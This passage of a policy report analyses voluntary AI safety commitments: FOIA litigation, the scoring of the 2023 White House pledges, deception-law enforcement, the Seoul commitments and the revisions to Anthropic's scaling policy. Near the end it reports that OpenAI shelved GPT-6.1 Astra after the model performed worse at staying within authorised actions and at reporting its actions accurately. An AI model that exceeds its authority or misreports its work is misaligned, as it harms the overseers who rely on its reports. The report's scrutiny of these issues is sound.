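Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. The government says it drew the trusted partners from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence. Disclosing such a list to rivals could plausibly harm a developer, so the group may struggle to obtain the partners' names.

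Exemption 5 covers documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including legal advice, internal deliberation and communications with the President. It fits the draft order well, because the draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but it fits the finished framework less well. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished papers in which officials work out a policy, which an agency may withhold, from papers that state the policy it has adopted. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, but in 2013 a judge in the same Washington court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development despite the government's claim to that privilege.

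The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these claims by early December.

### What the suit can and cannot win

The judge decides afresh whether each exemption applies, and the government must justify each one. The judge may read the seven-page framework in private. Even where an exemption applies, the agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. That is its claim most open to doubt in the case of the framework, because the President's order already outlines the procedure publicly. A partial release, with the technical passages blacked out, would give the coalition much of what it asked for.

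If the group wins, it will get only the records. The judge cannot decide in this case whether the framework is lawful or sensible, or order the agencies to take comments on it. FOIA does not cover the developers' own files, and it does not require an agency to write down an explanation it never recorded. The second limit may already matter for the question of legal authority, because the only record the government identified on that subject is the draft order, dated nine days before the President signed the final version. Either the agencies hold no later legal analysis or their search missed it, and the group can challenge the search.

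Delay also favours the government. Protect Democracy argued in September that information about the framework could become outdated within weeks, because officials apply it to each new model. Three months later, the suit has produced only the document's title, date and length.

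## The 2023 White House commitments, scored and tested against deception law

The eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House are public, unlike the secret 2026 framework. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

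According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. test their systems before release, partly through independent experts;
2. share information about managing AI risks with each other, governments, civil society and academics;
3. invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights;
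4. help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways, such as watermarks, for users to tell when content is AI-generated;
6. report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as preventing cancer.

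A three-page document set out the terms. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Neither version covered a new model that was weaker than the company's existing ones.

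The White House did not set up any way to check whether the companies kept their word.

### How researchers turned the promises into scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signers. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. For example, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". To earn the point for this indicator, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks.

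The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts, security policies and model cards (documents describing a model and its uses). They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They searched by hand and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

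Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but the companies met about half the indicators, so even two people guessing in those proportions would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording and to differences in how much detail the companies published.

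A company's overall score is the percentage of the 30 indicators that it met, so commitments with more indicators carry more weight. Public reporting, with seven indicators, counts for more than three times as much as vulnerability reporting, with two. If every commitment counted equally, the average company would score 49% instead of 53%.

### One score worked through

The commitment on model weights has three indicators, and Anthropic met two of them.

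- **Secure storage.** A company had to describe security controls that specifically protected its weights. Anthropic had published a list of such controls, including a requirement that two people take part in sensitive actions, and it earned the point.
- **Insider threats.** A company had to have a programme for detecting insider threats to its models or AI services. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme, which earned the point.
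- **Limited access.** A company had to restrict access to the weights to staff who needed it for their jobs. Anthropic's policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. It did not earn the point.

Anthropic therefore scored 67% on this commitment, as did OpenAI and Microsoft. The missing point means only that Anthropic had not published the specific statement the researchers were looking for, not that any employee could copy the weights.

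The researchers may not have applied this criterion consistently. Cohere described limits on access to its cloud infrastructure and got no point, because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google got the point, but the researchers' only stated reason is that "necessary personnel" have access, with no mention of weights.

### What the scores show

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

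| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Vulnerability reporting | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and origin of content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The paper gives two figures for model-weight security because it is inconsistent about Palantir. The abstract gives an average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, and the introduction lists Palantir among the 11. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. Either way, most signers had published nothing that met the criteria. Wang and colleagues argue that this commitment made little sense for some of these companies, which largely do not develop models.

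The high score for watermarking is misleading because companies that made no audio or images, including Anthropic and Cohere, automatically received all four points. The eight companies whose models produced audio or images averaged 84%.

The score for vulnerability reporting is probably too low. The companies had promised either to offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws in their AI systems or to include those systems in an existing bounty programme. The researchers gave one point for each, so a company could keep its promise and score only 50%. Google, Amazon, Meta, Adobe and Inflection each did one of the two. If doing either had earned full marks, the average would have been 50%.

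The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, since membership itself could earn up to two of the 30 points, both for sharing information. The July 2023 signers also outscored the September group, 69% to 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suggest that the commitments better fit the July group's business practices.

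### When a zero means a broken promise

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, was a promise to publish information. A company that scored zero on any of the others may have kept its promise without saying so, possibly for good reason. A detailed public description of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. The researchers recognise this but argue that companies could say more without endangering security, since at least one company had met each of the three indicators.

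High scores do not prove compliance either, because the researchers relied on companies' own statements. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though, as they note, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company might have tested its models anyway.

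Public reporting is different because a company that publishes nothing has not done what it promised. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations that met the researchers' criterion, which required tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. Cohere got no point even though it had published tests for toxicity and bias, so a missing point does not prove that a company published nothing.

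The evidence of an unkept promise is stronger for adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The commitment called for companies to publish the results of the tests they used to judge whether a model was fit for release. Google and Amazon both described such tests in their technical reports but did not publish the results. These are the clearest unkept promises in the study, unless the commitments did not cover the models.

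Some companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bounty programme without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems. No official was responsible for checking either statement.

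An earlier assessment relied even more on what the companies reported about themselves. For the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information or reporting to the public, which broadly matches the later scores.

### The commitments after the change of administration

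When the Biden administration announced the commitments, it said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but, as Wang and colleagues point out, did not cancel the commitments. Under their own terms, the commitments last until regulations cover the same issues, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI. They therefore probably still stand, although the officials who obtained them have left.

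In July 2026, Anthropic was still publishing an account of how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The researchers had praised an earlier version that listed each commitment next to the company's actions. Anthropic says it organised the 2026 version by area of focus because the frameworks overlap.

The scores are now two years old and cover models the companies have since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' own safety frameworks, not what the companies did about the 2023 commitments, so their results do not update these scores.

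### The case for treating a broken pledge as deception

The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the FTC could use its power over misleading statements to enforce the July 2023 commitments. It disagreed with the many commentators who said after the announcement that nobody could enforce them.

Senior figures from each company publicly accepted the commitments at the White House. Several companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, then repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act when a company breaks a promise it made to consumers in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. It also looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so cautious wording such as "developing" or "prioritizing" does not necessarily protect the company.

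The FTC later took a similar position on promises about data. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency as saying that companies selling access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". That warning was about using customers' data to train models. A pledge to the President about preventing the theft of model weights is less like an ordinary sales promise than a commitment to customers about their data.

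### The Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield precedents

The best precedents come from privacy. Under the US-EU Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, an American company could receive personal data from Europe if it publicly declared that it followed certain privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply.

The simplest cases were about false claims of membership. In 2014, the FTC settled with twelve companies, including three American football teams, that claimed to take part in Safe Harbor after their certifications had lapsed. The FTC did not have to examine how the companies handled data.

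In 2011, the FTC alleged that Google's conduct in launching Buzz, a social network, had broken the Safe Harbor principles because it had used information from Gmail accounts for a new purpose without giving users proper notice or choice. Google settled, and the resulting order barred it from misrepresenting its compliance with any privacy programme. The next year, Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The charges included misstating its compliance with an advertising industry code.

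These cases show how a voluntary promise can become binding. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. An AI developer that settled a case over a safety pledge could come under a similar order, which typically lasts 20 years.

The comparison has limits because Safe Harbor had written principles and a public list of members who had to recertify every year, while the 2023 commitments have no certification process or agreed standard for compliance. As Kelley Drye concedes, most of the FTC's privacy cases also ended in settlements, so judges have seldom tested the theory behind them.

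### Which of the eight commitments could be false

The FTC could most easily bring a case over public reporting. It would need to show that the commitments covered a model and that the company had not published the promised information. In 2023, Kelley Drye considered this commitment and the one on testing specific enough to enforce. A company that released a major new model with no outside testing would have broken the testing commitment. A case against a company that tested too little would be harder to bring, because the text does not specify how much testing is enough.

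Vulnerability reporting is also easy to check, since a bounty programme has to be public to attract outsiders. The eight companies that scored zero had published no programme that met the researchers' criteria.

Three commitments mix checkable promises with vague ones:

- **Model weights.** The promise to restrict access to staff who need it could be false, but the proof would be inside the company. The FTC could demand those records in an investigation, whereas a researcher has to rely on what the company publishes.
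- **Information sharing.** The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information, which sets no minimum. They also promised to establish or join a forum on safety standards, and every signer had done that by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.
- **Watermarking.** The companies agreed to develop "robust" systems for marking audio and images but gave no deadline. The promise covers only products introduced after the watermarking system exists, so a company that is slow to develop one may never break it.

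The commitments on societal research and society's greatest challenges are too vague to support a case. Almost any company could point to something it had done to advance privacy or protect children. Wang and colleagues gave points for modest steps on these indicators because the commitments set no standard.

A company takes a greater legal risk when it claims to have met a commitment than when it first makes one. The promises were mostly about the future and left room for interpretation, whereas a statement that a company has already included its AI systems in a bounty programme is either true or false. The progress reports that the researchers want companies to publish would therefore inform the public and also give the FTC better material for a case, which would give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against publishing them.

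### The limits of deception law

The FTC would have to show that a broken pledge was material to customers. Its 1983 policy statement presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material, but a company can rebut this presumption. Materiality is easier to argue for a pledge to report an AI system's limitations, since a hospital needs to know them when choosing a system. It is harder to argue for a pledge to protect model weights. If thieves steal a chatbot's weights, its customers get the same service as before, and the people the thieves harm may never have used it. The law is therefore a poor fit for pledges about catastrophic risk, where most potential victims are not customers.

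Outsiders can send the FTC a complaint, but the agency decides which cases to bring, and its main public initiative on AI deception in 2026 concerned ideological steering. Private individuals also cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, as the D.C. Circuit held in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973).

State law offers another route. Kelley Drye notes that states have almost identical powers over deceptive practices, and many state laws also let consumers sue, usually if they can show that the deception caused them a loss. California goes further and specifically bans certain false statements by frontier developers.

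Even a successful case might not make a company safer. The company could settle by agreeing to describe its practices accurately, or announce that it no longer follows the 2023 commitments. Deception law could still apply to its earlier statements, but it would not require the company to renew the commitments. Karnofsky warns that companies will promise less if every promise is permanent. His warning applies here too, because a company that expects lawsuits over its pledges has a reason to make them vaguer.

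### Enforcement so far

Kelley Drye predicted that the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce the commitments. More than three years later, neither the FTC nor any state appears to have brought a case over any of them or over another AI developer's broken safety pledge.

The cases they have brought concern products. In September 2024, the FTC announced five actions under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Benesch, the actions targeted companies that made misleading claims about their use of AI or its benefits to consumers.

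A Texas case was more closely related to safety. That same month, the state's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. The settlement required the company to disclose more about its measurements. The claim was easy to challenge because it was a number advertised to customers, and the 2023 commitments contain nothing like it.

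A developer could also be sued over AI safety without having made a pledge, because claims of product liability, negligence and failure to warn are about the harm a product does. *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale* (2026) discusses a Florida suit against OpenAI in connection with these claims.

### Investors as enforcers

Investors can sue over misleading safety statements without waiting for a regulator. In an ordinary fraud case, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money as a result.

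A mining case provides a precedent. In 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers. Shareholders alleged that the company had misled them by saying safety was its priority and reporting a low accident rate. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. General statements of good intentions are harder to sue over. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York dismissed a claim based on a health insurer's broad statements that it was committed to following the law.

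These cases matter more to AI developers as they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on October 26, describes its corporate structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". If a prospectus contains a material falsehood when the offering goes ahead, people who bought the shares can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. An exaggerated safety claim is therefore riskier in a prospectus than in a blog post.

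Anthropic also warns investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports a further warning that the company's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Such warnings inform investors and also protect the company, because a shareholder who read them would struggle to claim that it had hidden the danger. They protect it less if the danger has already materialised. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a problem it already knows about as merely possible.

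In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the filing makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On proposals to slow AI development, he reads it as committing Anthropic to host outside evaluators but to do the rest only if the whole industry does. Investors have few grounds to sue over safety when a prospectus makes few promises about it.

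Investors' interests also differ from the public's. A shareholder suing for fraud has to show a financial loss, usually a fall in the share price when the truth came out. If a developer quietly dropped an expensive safety measure and its profits rose, shareholders might have lost nothing, even though everyone else faced a greater risk.

Anthropic's legal form partly addresses this. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue to enforce that balance. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

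## The Seoul commitments and company frameworks that their authors can rewrite

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments were more demanding than the first White House pledges, made ten months earlier. Each company promised to write and publish its own framework for managing severe risks.

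### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the terms. The companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. It would also explain how it meant to stay below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

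The companies also promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, and to explain what role, if any, outsiders played in assessing risks and checking compliance.

The deadline and the promise to stop made these terms firmer than those of 2023, but the companies kept most of the important decisions for themselves. Each would choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

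The companies also said that, because the science was still developing, their approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs "may evolve in the future", as long as they published updates with their reasons. One of those paragraphs contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable, so a company could apparently drop even that promise by publishing an explanation.

### Who met the Paris deadline

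The deadline was the easiest term to check. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. Google DeepMind had updated its framework, and OpenAI had reported on its progress. Anthropic had published its framework in 2023.

xAI's document was only a draft. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that date in May 2025, and finished the framework in August.

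The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 20 organisations that eventually agreed to the commitments. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026. Even if all twelve had signed at Seoul, at least eight signers still had no framework a year after the deadline. The commitments provide no penalty for this.

Nonprofits did the checking. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the published frameworks, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, kept a public tracker of the signers. Outsiders could easily see whether a company had published a framework, but much less easily whether it was following it, as a dispute over one of Google's models soon showed.

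### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card or any other report on its safety tests. It explained that the release was experimental. In mid-April it published a short model card that gave few test results and did not mention Google's safety framework. It published a fuller version with results on severe risks at the end of April, about five weeks after the release.

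That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. It asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that had tested each model. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through safety checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

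Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise the critics had in mind. Google had promised to assess risks before deployment, and the late model card does not show that it failed to do so, because a company can test a model without publishing the results. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because people deciding in March whether to rely on the model had no safety information from Google. But the companies never agreed how soon after a release they would publish anything, so Google could publish five weeks after the release and still say it had complied.

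The parliamentarians seem to have recognised this gap, since they asked Google to define deployment and provide a timetable. But this was a public appeal, and Google did not have to grant either request.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's framework has changed more visibly than most, because the company keeps a public log of amendments. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the next level. The company expected that level, ASL-3, to impose "difficult, binding constraints", and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability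 Scaling*, a submission welcoming British support for such policies.

In a footnote to the 2023 version, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

Williams and Freund describe how the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A footnote had therefore made the pause commitment depend on competitors' behaviour for more than a year before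 the 2026 revision.

Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025, shortly before the terms it changed would have applied. When it announced the original policy, Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to prepare each level in advance, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups.

On May 14, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later, the company activated ASL-3 for the first time. It reasoned that criminals seeking help with weapons were more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it. That may be right, but the company had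 known for months that its models were approaching ASL-3, and it changed the security standard just days before having to meet it.

### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and amended it four more times by July. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
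|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for automated AI research, each tied to safeguards that Anthropic had to meet | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. The most demanding safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry |
| Pausing | "We will pause training" if a model in training needs better security than Anthropic has in place | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing" |
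| Amendment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose, and the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect | The same people propose and approve. Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect or on the same day |
| Non-compliance | Anthropic "will" periodically release information on internal reports of possible breaches | The board gets quarterly updates. Anthropic "may" tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk |
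| Outside review | A yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its procedures, plus advice from outside experts | The same yearly check, plus a review of risk reports in limited cases |

The new terms on pausing are unlikely to apply often. Anthropic commits to delay on two grounds. The first is that it is ahead, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and the delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that it has contained the risk. Neither commitment applies if a single careless company is close behind. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and admits that it will often lack the information to know.

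The threshold for automated research has changed the most. In the 2025 version, a model crossed the lower of two research thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The February version replaced both thresholds with a single one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. Under the latest wording, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Anthropic says this is because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration.

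This definition also determines when outside review is required. Anthropic must commission a review if a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. When Anthropic raises the threshold, it also postpones this review.

Some of the amendments made the policy stricter. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to help keep it to its mission, has been able to demand an external review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details. Employees who report a breach can now choose between at least two recipients. If the case for going ahead with a model rests largely on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

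### Did the revision break the Seoul commitments?

Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the commitments the company signed in Seoul in 2024. It agreed then not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The new policy lets it go ahead with a model it considers very risky in absolute terms, provided that it acknowledges the risk, explains why the benefits justify it and gets the required approvals.

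Anthropic's revision probably did not break the Seoul commitments, because the signers agreed that they could change their approaches if they published their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. But if that clause covers the promise not to deploy, each of the other signers can also drop the promise by publishing its reasons.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused and its competitors did not, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In its announcement of the revision, Anthropic (2026) added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable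 state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The company says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to rewrite the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept the promise and relied on the footnote when the time came, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they worry that companies that used Anthropic's framework as a model will loosen their own without adding Anthropic's new reports and goals.

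They also think Anthropic could have kept more commitments that do not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. The collective action problem is a weak answer to this criticism, because a board vote takes little effort and a company can hold one whatever its competitors do.

Wildeford had described the same problem a year earlier as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each gains by cutting corners. Wildeford's example of backtracking was Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition. Wildeford concluded that voluntary commitments are a useful first step but will probably have to become binding. Anthropic largely agrees, writing in the policy that having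 third parties oversee all the leading developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

### The November 2026 statement

Other critics were harsher. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, although it "has quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

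*AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signers by November 24. The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos and part of a movement that wants faster AI development, also signed. People with such different views of AI risk could agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its reputation without agreeing on what it should do instead.

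The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate for future models, but Williams and Freund found that the February revision did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic announced that revision and defended it in public, so "quietly" describes it poorly. That defence is the company's fullest reply to the charge. "Quietly" better describes the May 2025 change to the insider standard, which most people would have noticed only by reading the log of amendments.

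The share sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. Some investors may have stayed away because of the statement, but many others bought shares.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months earlier, OpenAI had held back a model under its own standards. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had been expected in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the following month. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model stayed within what it was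 authorised to do, and the other tested how it reported its actions.

OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market, and no regulator is known to have ordered it to. This is good evidence that a voluntary standard can affect a company's decisions.

OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence that a company would keep a promise that conflicted with its commercial interests. Customers do not want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI also had a business reason to hold the model back. The delay was also short, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The pause that Anthropic once promised could have lasted much longer and would have protected mainly people who were not its customers. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of where the bar was and how far the model fell short of it, so they might never have known if the company had lowered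 the bar and released the model.

### Broken, amended and unbreakable promises

Critics often describe all these episodes as broken promises, but they involve different failures with different remedies.

A company breaks a commitment when it fails to do something that was due. The signers that had no framework by the Paris summit broke theirs, as did xAI when it missed its own deadline for a final version. Outsiders can prove such a failure if the promise was specific and the facts are public, but no one has the power to impose a consequence.

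Anthropic amended its ASL-4 promise, insider standard and pause commitment before the old terms applied. It cannot have broken a promise to pause if the conditions for pausing never arose. But the amendments harm people who relied on the old terms, and they undermine the idea that a company can bind itself in advance. Public reporting of breaches does not address these harms, because there is no breach to report. A notice period would help more, as would a rule that the old terms continue to cover any model already in training.

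Other commitments are so loosely worded that a company can hardly break them. Google's critics faced this problem with the Seoul promise of transparency, which has no deadline. Under its current policy, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard, "would strongly consider" a pause, and "may" disclose a serious breach. No outside evidence could show that it had failed to consider a pause strongly enough. The best time to object to such wording is when the company publishes it.

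Amendments and loose wording could also matter in court. Wildeford points out that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies normally do. A victim could use the fact that most developers keep a safeguard as evidence against one that dropped it, but the victim's case weakens if most developers have dropped it too. A company that loosens its framework may therefore lower the standard for its competitors as well as itself.

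### Who can object to an amendment

Anthropic's board has the final say on changes to the policy. It must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. The Trust may still have more influence than that suggests, because Anthropic designed it to elect a majority of the directors. The Trust must also approve some risk reports and the choice of external reviewers, so it has more formal power over how Anthropic applies the policy than over its contents.

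Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate. Reporting does not help an employee who thinks an amendment is a mistake, because following a properly approved amendment is not a breach. They can argue against it internally or criticise it in public. The company has promised not to stop staff from raising safety concerns by using non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer.

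People outside Anthropic have no formal role in amending its voluntary policy. Anthropic invited comments on the 2025 version by email but did not promise to answer them. The firm that does the yearly check examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, and reviewers of risk reports examine its reasoning about particular models, but neither is responsible for judging whether an amendment was justified. The Seoul signers agreed to share some information with their home governments but gave those governments no power to reject a change. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so amending the voluntary policy does not necessarily change those duties.

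Outsiders may also learn of a change too late to influence it. Anthropic has to consult the Trust, but it can publish an amendment on the day it takes effect. Unlike a US agency adopting a legislative rule, Anthropic does not have to take public comments on a draft or wait 30 days after publishing the final text.

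## The 2026 White House accord and its outside auditors

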